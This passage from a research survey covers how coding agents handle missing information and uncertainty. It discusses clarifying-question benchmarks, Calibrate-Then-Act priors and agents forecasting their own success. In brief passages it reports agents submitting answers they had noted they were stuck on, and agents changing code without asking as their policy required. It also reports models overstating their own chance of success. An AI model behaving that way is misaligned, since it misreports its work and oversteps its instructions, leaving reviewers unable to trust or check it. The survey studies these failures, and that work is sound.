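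Interaction raised success by up to 74% relative to the same model's Hidden score. Claude Haiku 3.5 had this largest gain. It solved 26.8% of the issues with interaction, which implies a Hidden score of about 15% and a gain of about 11 percentage points. With interaction, Haiku 3.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 3.5 both reached about 80% of their Full scores, while DeepSeek-V2 reached 59% and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

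The detection test used three prompts. The neutral one told the agent to ask if anything was unclear, the moderate one told it to ask unless it was sure nothing was missing, and the strong one told it that its success depended on having every detail. Each cell below gives the accuracy, followed in brackets by the share of complete issues the agent asked about needlessly and the share of stripped issues it failed to ask about.

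| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% (8%, 44%) | 74% (10%, 42%) | 89% (3%, 18%) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% (0%, 81%) | 84% (24%, 9%) | 76% (36%, 10%) |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% (0%, 97%) | 57% (2%, 90%) | 63% (6%, 66%) |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% (30%, 31%) | 57% (8%, 83%) | 51% (4%, 94%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% (46%, 57%) | 47% (95%, 9%) | 52% (93%, 6%) |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% (0%, 100%) | 50% (0%, 100%) | 50% (0%, 100%) |

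A model that never asks scores 50%, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. DeepSeek-V2 asked less when the prompt encouraged questions more strongly. When the prompt didn't mention questions, the models almost never asked any. All six models are now old, and the large improvement from Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4 suggests that current models do better.

These accuracies probably overstate the models' ability, because the summaries look very different from the original issues and half of the test cases are underspecified. Suppose that only 10 requests in 100 lacked something important. At the rates in the table, Sonnet 3.5 with the moderate prompt would ask questions on about 9 of those 10, but also on about 22 of the 90 complete requests, so 7 in 10 of its questions would be needless. For Sonnet 4 with the strong prompt, about 1 in 4 would be needless. The test also unfairly counts only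 questions asked in the first three turns. An agent that read the code for ten turns and then asked a good question would be marked as having missed the gap.

Reading the code first seems to produce better questions. The two Sonnet models usually explored the repository, then asked roughly four questions about things they couldn't find out themselves. When its prompt forced it to ask, Qwen 3 Coder immediately asked the user six questions but obtained only slightly more new information than Sonnet 4. DeepSeek-V2 asked the user how a piece of code was currently implemented, which it could have looked up.

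### HiL-Bench: gaps that appear during the work

In *HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, April 2026), the agent discovers most of the gaps only after it has started. Annotators put three to five "blockers", gaps that prevent a correct solution, into each of 150 coding tasks and 150 database-query tasks. In 42% of blockers a value is missing, such as what a parser should return when it fails. In 36% the wording is ambiguous, and in 22% two requirements contradict each other.

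The annotators make sure that the answer to each blocker is not in the project and is too hard to guess, so only the user can resolve the blocker. They keep a task only if reference models solve it at most 5% of the time without help and at least one model approaches 90% when given all the answers. The agent can ask questions through a tool that uses a fixed language model to compare each question with the list of blockers and returns either the stored answer or "irrelevant question".

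A score called Ask-F1 penalises needless questions. Let P be the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and R the share of blockers that it resolves by asking. Then:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

This is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either share is low. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers has R = 0.8 but P = 0.08, so it scores only 0.145.

The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

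| Model | Coding, all information | Coding, must ask | Ask-F1 | Database, all information | Database, must ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% |

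The collapse makes the models' judgement about any single gap look worse than it is, because one unresolved blocker is enough to fail the task. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the database blockers. If its misses were independent, it would clear all of an average task's 3.8 blockers in about 15% of attempts and succeed at least once in three attempts about 40% of the time, which is almost exactly its score. GPT-5.4 resolved only 23% of the blockers but scored much higher than the same calculation predicts, so its successful questions were probably concentrated in a few tasks.

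The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely detected missing information. Opus 4.6 often did, but in 45% of the failures classed as misalignment with the task, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. A better uncertainty estimate would not have helped in those cases, because the agent did not act on the estimate it already had.

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B to ask better questions. The model received 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. It also received a final reward based on the share of blockers it found. Under the first two rewards alone, asking a question raises the expected reward when the question has more than a one-in-four chance of being relevant. Training improved Ask-F1 and task success on new tasks, and a model trained only on database tasks also asked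 better questions on coding tasks.

Every task in HiL-Bench contains blockers, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would avoid asking the user questions when a request is complete. Ambig-SWE tests that, and a developer choosing a model would want results from both benchmarks.

### Separating doubt about the request from doubt about the action

Matsnev's prompt, described earlier, elicits the two kinds of doubt as separate numbers, and both stay in the history for later steps.

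Developers cannot use the request number directly as a probability. When Matsnev raised the cut-off for asking from 0.5 to 0.75, the share of vague household requests that GPT-5.1 asked about fell from 48% to 4%, evidently because it had rated most of those requests near the middle of the scale. The higher cut-off worked better with DeepSeek-v3.2, which still asked about 98% of the vague requests, while the share of its questions that were warranted rose from 59% to 80%. Each model therefore needs its own cut-off, fitted on labelled requests.

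The longer prompt changed task success little on average, but on a benchmark of simulated websites, success fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. In the failed runs, Matsnev often found long arguments about whether the goal was complete, followed by a brief justification of the action.

*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) avoids this problem by giving the two jobs to separate agents. One reads the run's history and looks for missing information, while the other explores the repository and edits the code. On a version of SWE-bench Verified with details removed from the issues, the pair solved 69.4% of the issues with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a summary of the research, the model solved 54.8% without asking questions and 70.4% when given the full issues.

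The pair also asked questions where they were needed. The summary reports that it asked on 68.8% of the issues, with around three questions on each. It solved 76.9% of the others, almost the same as the 77.6% the model solved when it couldn't ask questions. This implies that asking raised success from about 44% to 66% on the issues where the pair did ask. With Kimi K2.6, the pair reached the same overall score but asked on 87% of the issues, with nearly nine questions on each.

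Edwards and Schuster's original abstract called this "well-calibrated uncertainty", while another version says "well-calibrated information-seeking behavior". The second is more accurate, because asking more often on harder tasks doesn't show that any stated probability is right. Surprisingly, Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half of the stripped issues without asking anything, perhaps partly because it had memorised the originals. Trinh and colleagues avoided SWE-bench Verified because frontier models have memorised many of its problems.

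*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, also separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's prediction, using a tool's parameters and the values each one can take. It uses an expected-value calculation to choose a question. The method suits a command with a few settings better than an open-ended code change, which has no list of parameters.

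An agent can miss a vague request if it uses the simpler approach of generating several solutions and checking whether they disagree. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports that models often settle on the same wrong interpretation every time, so the solutions agree and the agent gets no warning.

### Choosing the question

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) looked for the properties of a useful question and then trained a model to ask questions with those properties. They removed different kinds of information from issues and measured the effect on an agent's success. Error information, such as a stack trace, appeared to matter most, followed by details of how to implement the fix, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. As a rough test of whether a user could answer each question, they checked whether the full issue contained the answer. Users can usually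 share a stack trace, for example, but few could describe the order in which a program's internal components run.

CLARITI is a model with 8 billion parameters. Its training rewarded questions that were specific to the issue, not already answered in it, answerable by the user and about the more important kinds of information. On 250 issues with details removed, a separate coding agent solved 22.4% without any questions, 35.6% with GPT-5's questions and 36.8% with CLARITI's. CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is only three issues, but it asked 3.0 questions on average, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

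When the researchers left out the reward for answerable questions, the agent's success rate fell to 24.4%. They conclude that unanswerable questions hurt performance by filling the agent's context with useless text. However, the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%. The agent solved 29.6% of the issues with GPT-5 nano's questions, which were also answerable 34% of the time, so something else must have contributed to the drop.

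None of these rewards directly measures whether an answer would change the code. *CONTRA* (2026) selects questions on that basis, and with a limit of five questions it identified the necessary ones better than three other methods on all four models tested. But the choice of question should also depend on how much harm a wrong patch would do, not just on how often an answer would change the patch, because some wrong patches are far more harmful than others.

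Suppose a user writes, "Stop logging people out so soon", and the agent finds a five-minute session limit in a settings file. Its best guess is to raise the limit to 30 minutes. It could ask how long sessions should last, or whether a security rule requires the current limit. If a rule does, the right patch keeps the limit and adds a warning before logout. The times below are in minutes.

| | How long should sessions last? | Does a security rule require the limit? |
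|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer changes the patch | 60% | 20% |
| Loss from the wrong patch | 5 | 200 |
| Expected loss that the answer prevents | 3 | 40 |
| Cost to the user | 5 | 15 |
| Net gain from asking | −2 | 25 |

The user can correct a wrong number of minutes quickly, but breaking a security rule would mean undoing a release and reporting the breach. The security question costs more because the user has to check with a colleague. It is still the better question, although its answer is only a third as likely to change the patch. (Building the warning without asking would be a worse guess than raising the limit. It would be wrong 80% of the time, and with an hour of rework each time the expected loss would be 48.)

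A short question burdens the user mainly by interrupting them. Once the agent has decided to ask about the security rule, adding the other question to the same message might take the user only one more minute, which would make it worth asking too. But if the user could answer the security question only 37% of the time, the rate for CLARITI's questions, asking it would prevent an expected loss of 14.8, less than the 15 needed to justify asking.

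To estimate the 60% and the 20%, the agent can write a patch for each plausible answer and add up the probabilities of the answers that lead to a different patch. It has to list the possible answers because repeated attempts at the original request may all make the same assumption.

### Asking early or trying first

An early question can prevent a lot of wasted work, but the agent may not yet know what to ask. When Trinh and colleagues let Opus 4.6 read the database tasks and ask questions but not inspect the databases, the share of blockers it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because they are often visible in the task description. Reading files and running harmless queries requires no effort from the user, so an agent should almost always do both before asking.

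Asking too late is also risky, because the agent may already have built on a wrong assumption. According to the summary of Edwards and Schuster's work, the single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the run. The two-agent version asked 42% early and 43% in the middle, and it solved more issues. The second agent may have helped in other ways, so this is only weak evidence about timing.

The alternative is to make a first attempt that the user can easily undo. In the logout example, the agent could put its change on a separate branch, where it affects nobody until someone reviews it. If the reviewer catches every wrong patch and each one takes 20 minutes to deal with, asking about the security rule first would prevent an expected loss of 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes, which is less than the 15 minutes lost by asking. If the reviewer misses half of the wrong patches, the expected loss is 0.2 × (0.5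 × 20 + 0.5 × 200) = 22 minutes, so the agent should ask first.

Passing tests can't replace that review. *The tests passed the patch still guessed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes nine runs on a request that left open whether a change should be local or shared. In five runs, the agent stopped to ask, as the experiment's policy required. In the other four, it changed the code without asking, and the code passed every test. Nine runs are too few to estimate a rate, but the result is unsurprising because tests can't detect a wrong choice that nobody wrote a test for.

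First attempts are most useful when the user doesn't yet know what is missing. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user whose online checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries the payment. Timed-out payments have usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The user doesn't know this, so the agent can't learn it by asking them. It has to find it in the logs or learn it from a complaint after the first attempt.

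Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind, called TiGanEval, and gave each agent four attempts at each task. After each failure, the agent received a report of one visible problem. GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded on 10.9% of the tasks at the first attempt and 29.7% by the fourth, compared with 64.1% when it had the full requirements from the start. Across the eight strongest models, 40% of the reported problems remained after two more attempts. The agents often fixed the reported case without finding the rule behind it. Their first attempts were considerably better when they were told to investigate the project and treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed.

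An agent that tries a task before asking questions should therefore list its assumptions so that the reviewer knows what to check. It doesn't need to list an assumption about a button's colour, because the user will see a wrong colour and can correct it in a minute. But it should ask about a session limit before making the change, because a limit that breaks a security rule looks like a finished fix.

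## Giving the agent an explicit prior: Calibrate-Then-Act

A coding agent can resolve many of its uncertainties itself by running a test or reading a file, but it has to decide whether each check is worth running. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) splits this decision into two parts. A separate estimator produces a prior, the probability of each possibility before the agent checks. A program then writes these probabilities into the agent's prompt, and the language model reasons about what to do with them.

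### The box-opening problem

Ding and colleagues first tried this on a puzzle adapted from one the economist Martin Weitzman analysed in 1979. One of several boxes contains a prize worth 1. At each turn, the agent can either commit to a box, which ends the game, or open one to see whether the prize is inside. Each opening multiplies the final reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a wrong guess earns nothing.

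The basic rule is to commit when the best box's probability p exceeds γ. With two boxes the rule is exact, because opening either box reveals where the prize is. Looking first is therefore worth γ, while committing is worth p. This rule is the earlier threshold for asking a question, p > 1 − c/L, with L = 1 and c = 1 − γ.

With three or more boxes, one look may not settle the matter, so looking is worth less than γ and the agent should sometimes commit below the threshold. Let q be the probability of the best box and V′ the value of the game that remains if that box turns out to be empty. The value of the game is then

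V = max{q, γ[q + (1 − q)V′]}

If three boxes are equally likely and γ is 0.4, committing immediately earns 0.33 on average. Opening one box first earns 0.4 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 0.27, so the agent should commit even though its chance of being right, 0.33, is below γ.

The researchers gave 100 three-box games to Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| Prior in the prompt | Reasoning before acting | Games played optimally | Average reward |
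|---|---|---|---|
| No | Off | 11% | 0.441 |
| No | On | 23% | 0.476 |
| Yes | Off | 20% | 0.436 |
| Yes | On | 94% | 0.625 |

Perfect play would have earned 0.649. The first two rows show little about the model's reasoning, because nobody can play well without knowing the probabilities. In one of those games, the model assumed the boxes were equally likely and correctly concluded that it should guess at once, but it couldn't know which box to choose.

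The last two rows are more informative. In a game with probabilities of 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28 and a γ of 0.2, the model without reasoning opened the least likely box, then the most likely one, and then guessed the third, for a reward of at most 0.04. With reasoning, it calculated an expected reward of 0.68 for guessing the most likely box and 0.192 for opening it first, so it guessed that box immediately.

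### The file-reading task

The coding version asks for a fact from a data table, such as the average of the salary column. The table is a CSV file, which stores each row as a line of text. To read it correctly, the agent must know three things about the format:

- the delimiter between values (a comma, a semicolon or a tab)
- the quote character around text (single or double)
- the number of header rows to skip (0 or 1).

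This gives 12 possible formats, and only the right one leads to the answer. At the start, the agent sees only the filename. For example, `_eu` in the name makes a semicolon more likely, and `_tsv` makes a tab more likely.

The agent can test an attribute, which always reveals its true value, or write and run code that reads the file using its best guess at the format. Running code returns the output and any error messages. When the agent is ready, it submits an answer. A correct answer earns

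reward = dᵤᵁ × d꜀ᶜ

where U is the number of tests, C the number of code runs, and dᵤ and d꜀ their discounts. A wrong answer earns 0. The prompt states both discounts. The researchers drew dᵤ at random between 0.5 and 1 and set d꜀ so that one code run was as expensive as half a test, one test, two tests or four.

The estimator is a language model with 4.4 million parameters, about two thousand times smaller than the agent. It reads the filename and gives a probability for each option. Trained on 1,400 files, it ranked the correct option first for 67% of the attributes.

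A larger predictor could hardly do better. The researchers chose each file's format at random, using probabilities that depended on the filename, so even someone who knew those probabilities exactly would often guess wrong. For the file `must_eu.csv`, the predictor gave 0.85 to a semicolon, 0.589 to double quotes and 0.607 to no skipped rows. If these figures are right, the best guesses for this file would be correct 68% of the time, averaged across the three attributes. Only four features of the filename matter, and they produce 16 kinds of filename, so a table of counts from the 1,400 files would probably have worked about as well as the predictor.

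### Test first or run at once

Suppose each test multiplies the reward by 0.9 and each code run multiplies it by 0.7. An agent that tests all three attributes and then runs its code once earns 0.9³ × 0.7 ≈ 0.51.

Suppose the agent runs its code at once and each guess has a 0.67 chance of being right. All three are right with probability 0.67³ = 0.30, and the reward is then 0.7. If any guess is wrong, the run fails. Assuming the failure reveals nothing about the format, the agent must then do all three tests and run the code again, for a reward of 0.7 × 0.9³ × 0.7 = 0.36. The expected reward is 0.30 × 0.7 + 0.70 × 0.36, or about 0.46, so testing first is better.

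| Chance of guessing each attribute | Chance that all three are right | Test all three, then run | Run at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

The two strategies break even at about 0.76 per attribute. An agent that can't tell a file at 0.67 from one at 0.90 has to use the same strategy for both, which will be the wrong choice for one of them.

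The result also depends on how much the agent learns from a failure. If a failed run revealed the whole format, running immediately would earn 0.55 even at 0.67 per attribute, and would beat testing. A failed run probably reveals part of the format, because an error message or a jumbled column often shows which delimiter the file uses. The prior contains no information about how much a failure reveals, so the model has to judge that itself.

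An agent can also test only the least certain attributes. For `must_eu.csv`, testing the quotes and header rows and then guessing that the delimiter is a semicolon earns 0.54, more than either strategy in the table. In one published transcript for the same file, with discounts of 0.77 per test and 0.35 per run, an agent given the prior noted that one run reduces the reward as much as four tests. It then tested the quotes and the delimiter, even though the delimiter was the most certain attribute. After those two tests, the best it could expect was 0.160, compared with 0.186 if it had tested the quotes and header rows, again assuming that failures reveal nothing. Ding and colleagues present the transcript as an example of the behaviour they wanted, and the agent did weigh the discounts, but it should have tested the header rows instead of the delimiter.

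### What the prior added

The researchers compared agents given only instructions with agents also trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward over many practice tasks. The figures below are averages over the four cost ratios.

| Agent | Tests | Code runs | Correct answers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no prior | 2.67 | 1.42 | 95.8% | 0.229 |
| Prompted, with prior | 2.51 | 1.41 | 94.5% | 0.240 |
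| Trained, no prior | 2.13 | 1.39 | 99.7% | 0.259 |
| Trained, with prior | 1.98 | 1.46 | 99.1% | 0.268 |

The prior raised the reward by 0.011 without training and 0.009 with it. With the prior, both agents gave slightly fewer correct answers, but they also ran fewer tests, which raised the reward by more than the lost answers lowered it. Training alone raised the reward more than the prior did.

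The agent trained without a prior always tested something before running any code, however small the penalty for a run. It could in principle have learned what the filenames meant, since its training tasks followed the same pattern. The agent trained with the prior ran code first more often when the penalty for a run was small. Its advantage in reward was statistically significant only when that penalty was no larger than the penalty for one test. When a run carried the same penalty as two or four tests, the difference was negligible, as expected if testing first is usually right in those cases.

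A two-line rule could have matched the agent trained without a prior. Always running code first with the most probable format earned slightly less than the agent trained with the prior until a run was penalized as much as four tests, though the differences were not significant. At that penalty, always testing first did as well as the trained agent. A rule that switched between these strategies depending on the ratio of the two penalties would have earned an average reward of about 0.26. It would have needed the predictor but no reinforcement learning.

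The gain from the prior disappears quickly when the predictor gets worse. The researchers swapped the probabilities of the right and wrong options in 40% of the predictions, which lowered the predictor's accuracy to 52%. The agent's reward fell from 0.269 to 0.251, the same as when the prompt gave every option an equal probability, and lower than the 0.259 that the trained agent earned with no prior. When the prior gave 95% to an incorrect option, the reward fell to 0.203. The decline is gradual, which is why Ding and colleagues call the method robust, but a developer with a mediocre predictor would do better to leave its probabilities out of the prompt.

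### The model's own confidence as a prior

In a separate experiment, the uncertain quantity was the model's own knowledge. Qwen3-8B received 1,000 questions about obscure facts and could answer directly or retrieve a document first. Retrieval multiplied the reward by a factor γ between 0.1 and 0.65. Retrieval is worthwhile when γ times the chance of answering correctly with a document exceeds the chance without one.

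The model badly overestimated its chance of answering correctly without documents. It answered only 22.6% of the questions correctly that way, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.618, so that confidence must have averaged something like 84%. Isotonic regression, the step-function correction described earlier, reduced the ECE to 0.029.

As with the base-rate forecast earlier, a low ECE doesn't make the confidence estimates useful. The rewards are better evidence of whether they help. Always retrieving gave 57.8% correct answers, compared with 22.6% without documents, so an agent that knew only these two averages would retrieve whenever γ exceeded 0.226/0.578 = 0.39, and would earn a reward of about 0.26. The agent with the corrected confidence in its prompt earned 0.293, so the estimates do help it separate the questions it can answer from those it can't. However, the same model earned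 0.283 with no confidence in its prompt, so adding the corrected confidence, which had one-twentieth of the original calibration error, raised the reward by only 0.01.

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) cut a score's calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but decisions didn't improve, because knowing the chance of failure isn't enough to tell whether intervening would help.

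### Whether models act on numbers in a prompt

Qwen3-8B is a small model, so larger ones may make better use of a prior. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models to diagnose a patient as ill or healthy or to defer the decision. They then inferred the penalties for each kind of error that best explained a model's choices. For GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, 74.6% of choices fitted a consistent set of penalties when the prompt gave no probability, compared with 99.2% when it included the true probability of illness.

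GPT-5's own estimate, copied from a separate conversation, worked just as well (100%). The model could already produce the number but didn't use it reliably until it was given the number explicitly. This supports the idea behind Calibrate-Then-Act, but adding the probability also changed the costs implied by the models' choices, and the models deferred less. Yamin and colleagues also tried stating the costs in the prompt, but GPT-5 then moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of the settings.

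Newer models vary widely in how well they act on known probabilities and costs. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios in which a model works with an unreliable partner and is given all the probabilities and costs. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of the scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%, and all six bought unnecessary tests. Claude Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 of the 32 scenarios where testing first was wasteful. Of the 108 unnecessary tests, 61 would have had no value even if they had been free.

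In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also computed the probability updates for the models and gave them the exact results as text. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones. Even an exact estimate therefore doesn't guarantee a better choice. One alternative is to have a controller outside the model compute the decision, as in *Bayesian control for coding agents* (2026).

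### From a synthetic task to real repositories

The file-reading task poses a dilemma only because the researchers heavily penalize inspecting the file. In a real project, an agent can print the first three lines of a CSV file in a fraction of a second and will usually see all three attributes at once, so it doesn't need a prior. The trade-off matters for checks that take a lot of time or compute, such as a test suite that runs for an hour.

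Real tests are also less informative than the ones in this task. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that failed eight times to start a test because its command couldn't find the right module. Other agents cut off the test output before the useful part and had to run the test again. Even a clear pass proves less than opening a box does. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied eight open models on bug reports from real Python projects. About 30% of the runs in which the agent saw its tests pass still failed the benchmark's hidden tests.

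Agents nonetheless keep checking. After its first passing test, Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands, which made up 42% of the cost of those runs in one harness and 66% in another. In the first harness, at least 80% of the time, it then submitted the patch it already had. Telling it to submit once the relevant tests passed saved only 8.4% of the cost. An external rule that stopped the agent after two passes on the same patch saved 23%, but lowered the share of tasks solved by about 1 percentage point.

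This result suggests that a sentence in the prompt is a weak way to change a model's usual behavior. It isn't quite a test of Calibrate-Then-Act, because the instruction included no probabilities or costs. Yang and colleagues had also turned off the model's reasoning, and without reasoning Qwen3-8B failed to use the prior in the box game too.

The penalties are harder to determine, because nobody tells a coding agent that running a test multiplies its reward by 0.9. In the file-reading task, a wrong answer also only loses the reward, so the formula doesn't account for harm such as a deleted branch or a broken security rule. To include such harm, a developer would have to give some wrong actions a large negative reward and estimate how likely each one is.

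The method seems most useful for a narrow, frequent question whose past answers the team has recorded. Suppose the full test suite takes 60 minutes, and merging a breaking change loses the team 600 minutes. If the suite catches every such change, the agent can skip it when a change is more than 1 − 60/600 = 90% likely to be safe. The team's records might show that 99% of past documentation changes were safe, but only 80% of changes to the core code. With those two numbers in its prompt, the agent has good reason to skip the suite for documentation and run it for the core code.

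## Asking an agent to forecast its own success on SWE-bench Pro

A team with no past records can still get a probability by asking the agent how likely it is to succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour et al., 2026) tested such forecasts on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where an agent changes a real project and its patch must pass hidden tests without breaking existing features. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22.

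The researchers used prompts alone, with no special training, to get forecasts at different points:

- Before the work, the forecaster saw the task and the project but no attempt at a solution.
- During the work, it saw the run up to 25%, 50% or 75% of its length.
- After the work, it saw the finished patch and could read the project but not change it.
- In a bug-finding version of that last review, the prompt told it to look for defects in the patch.

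The table gives the average forecast, followed in brackets by the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Tasks solved | Before the work | After the work | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every model's average forecast is far too high. Before starting, Gemini 3 Pro gave nearly every task a probability of success close to 1. The study's Brier scores run from 0.26 to 0.78, worse than the 0.17 to 0.23 that would result from always forecasting each model's actual success rate.

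The AUROCs are imprecise because there were few successes. For estimates made after the work, a standard formula gives 95% intervals of about 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.42 to 0.68 for Opus 4.5, and 0.37 to 0.65 for Gemini 3 Pro. All three intervals include 0.5, the AUROC of random guessing.

### Why seeing the patch didn't help

All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work than after it, even though they had more information afterward. Kaddour and colleagues caution that the differences are not always significant, so this is only weak evidence that seeing a patch makes the forecasts worse. Surprisingly, though, there is no sign that it makes them better.

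A patch can mislead a reviewer by drawing attention to what it changes. Suppose an agent must stop a website from logging people out after five minutes. A forecaster who reads the project first sees that a settings file and the login server both impose a limit, and gives the agent a 50% chance of success. The agent then changes only the limit in the settings file, to 30 minutes, so the login server still logs people out after five. A reviewer who reads the patch finds the right file, a sensible number and a tidy explanation, and raises the forecast to 90%.

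Newer agents do make mistakes of this kind. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models long series of coding requests. For nine of the ten, the most common cause of failure was breaking behaviour that the request did not touch. Agents also left parts of requests undone. A reviewer can't see either problem by checking only the lines that changed.

Judging success after the task does help when the result is visible. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) asked eight models to judge their own performance as agents in physical settings, and all eight were more accurate after the task than before it, though still overconfident. A robot's camera can show whether the cup is on the table, but the effects of a patch appear only when somebody runs it.

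Forecasts made during the run were no better at detecting failure. For all three models, confidence fell between the 25% and 75% points of the run, but it fell by about the same amount in successful and failed runs. Stopping every run in which confidence dropped would therefore stop successful runs as well as failing ones. *Last Step Matters* (2026) also found that uncertainty measured partway through long research tasks is of limited use for predicting failure.

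Mid-run scores can also look better than they are. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) compared stated confidence with a score that decreases at every step, whatever the agent does. When all steps are pooled, this score can match or beat stated confidence because successful and failed runs differ in length.

### How much of the gap is the benchmark's fault

Some of the failures may have been correct patches. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Many of these have tests that require details missing from the task description, so a valid solution fails.

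An extreme assumption gives an upper limit on the effect. Suppose 30 of the 100 tasks were broken, and each model's patches for all 30 were correct but counted as failures. The true success rates would then be 65% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 57% for Opus 4.5 and 52% for Gemini 3 Pro. The forecasts made after the work by GPT-5.2-Codex (73%) and Opus 4.5 (61%) would no longer look very overconfident. The real effect is surely smaller, because no model is likely to have solved every broken task, and OpenAI also found tests so weak that incomplete patches pass.

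The ranking would still be poor under this assumption. If those 30 patches received forecasts like the other correct ones, GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC would rise only from 0.58 to about 0.65.

### Good calibration with almost no ranking

Platt scaling, the two-parameter correction described earlier, lowered the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts after the work from 0.42 to 0.01. The ranking stayed near chance because the correction preserves the order of the forecasts.

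Kaddour and colleagues do not say whether they fitted the correction on separate tasks. The usual practice, which CVS Health's *Confidence Score Calibration Demo* follows, is to fit on one set of cases and measure the error on another. An error of 0.01 looks too low for a test on new tasks. The success rate on 100 tasks typically varies by about 5 percentage points by chance, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would usually miss by more than 1 point. The tasks used for fitting and scoring probably overlapped, either directly or through cross-validation, which uses every task for both. On new tasks the error would likely be several points, still far below 0.42.

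The corrected forecasts vary little from task to task. If the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, then with an AUROC of 0.58 and a success rate of 35%, about two thirds of the corrected forecasts fall between 29% and 42%. They are calibrated, but they add little information beyond the model's average success rate on such tasks.

Suppose 65 of an agent's 100 patches are wrong, and a human reviewer has time to check 30. The agent sends the reviewer the 30 with the lowest forecasts of success. The same bell curves give how many of those 30 will be wrong.

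| Basis for choosing the 30 patches | Wrong patches among them |
|---|---|
| Chance | 19.5 |
| Forecasts with an AUROC of 0.58 | 21.7 |
| Forecasts with an AUROC of 0.75 | 26.0 |
| Forecasts with an AUROC of 0.90 | 29.1 |

A reviewer who uses the forecasts to choose which patches to check would check about two more wrong patches than one who chooses at random. Given the uncertainty in the AUROC, the difference could range from one fewer to five more. Of the 70 unchecked patches, 38% are right, compared with 35% under random selection.

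A reviewer with unlimited time can use the earlier threshold rule instead. Suppose a review takes 20 minutes and catches any mistake, and merging a wrong patch loses 60 minutes. The agent should then skip the review only if the patch has more than a 67% chance of being right. With raw forecasts averaging 73%, it would skip many reviews and lose an average of 39 minutes each time. With corrected forecasts, it would send every patch for review, at 20 minutes each. Calibration therefore helps considerably here, but the model's success rate alone would have led to the same decision.

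About 95% of the individual forecasts lie between 23% and 48%, so they change the decision to review a patch only if a wrong patch loses between about 26 and 39 minutes. If the loss is smaller, the agent should skip nearly all reviews, and if it is larger, the agent should review nearly all patches. The forecasts help most at a loss of 31 minutes, where they cut the total for 100 patches from 2,000 minutes to about 1,920. Perfect ranking would cut it to 1,300 minutes.

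### Telling the reviewer to find bugs

The bug-finding prompt lowered the average forecast by 12 to 15 points for every model and gave the best calibration of the three single forecasts. GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30, Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.66 to 0.53 and Opus 4.5's from 0.37 to 0.24.

Such a prompt can improve calibration even if the reviewer finds no real bugs. If a reviewer is overconfident, subtracting 13 points from every forecast brings the average closer to the actual success rate but doesn't change the ranking. The prompt adds information only if it lowers forecasts more for wrong patches than for correct ones. Kaddour and colleagues checked this by comparing the average forecast for patches that passed with the average for those that failed.

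| Model | Gap, ordinary review | Gap, looking for bugs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 1 point | 3 points | 0.69 |
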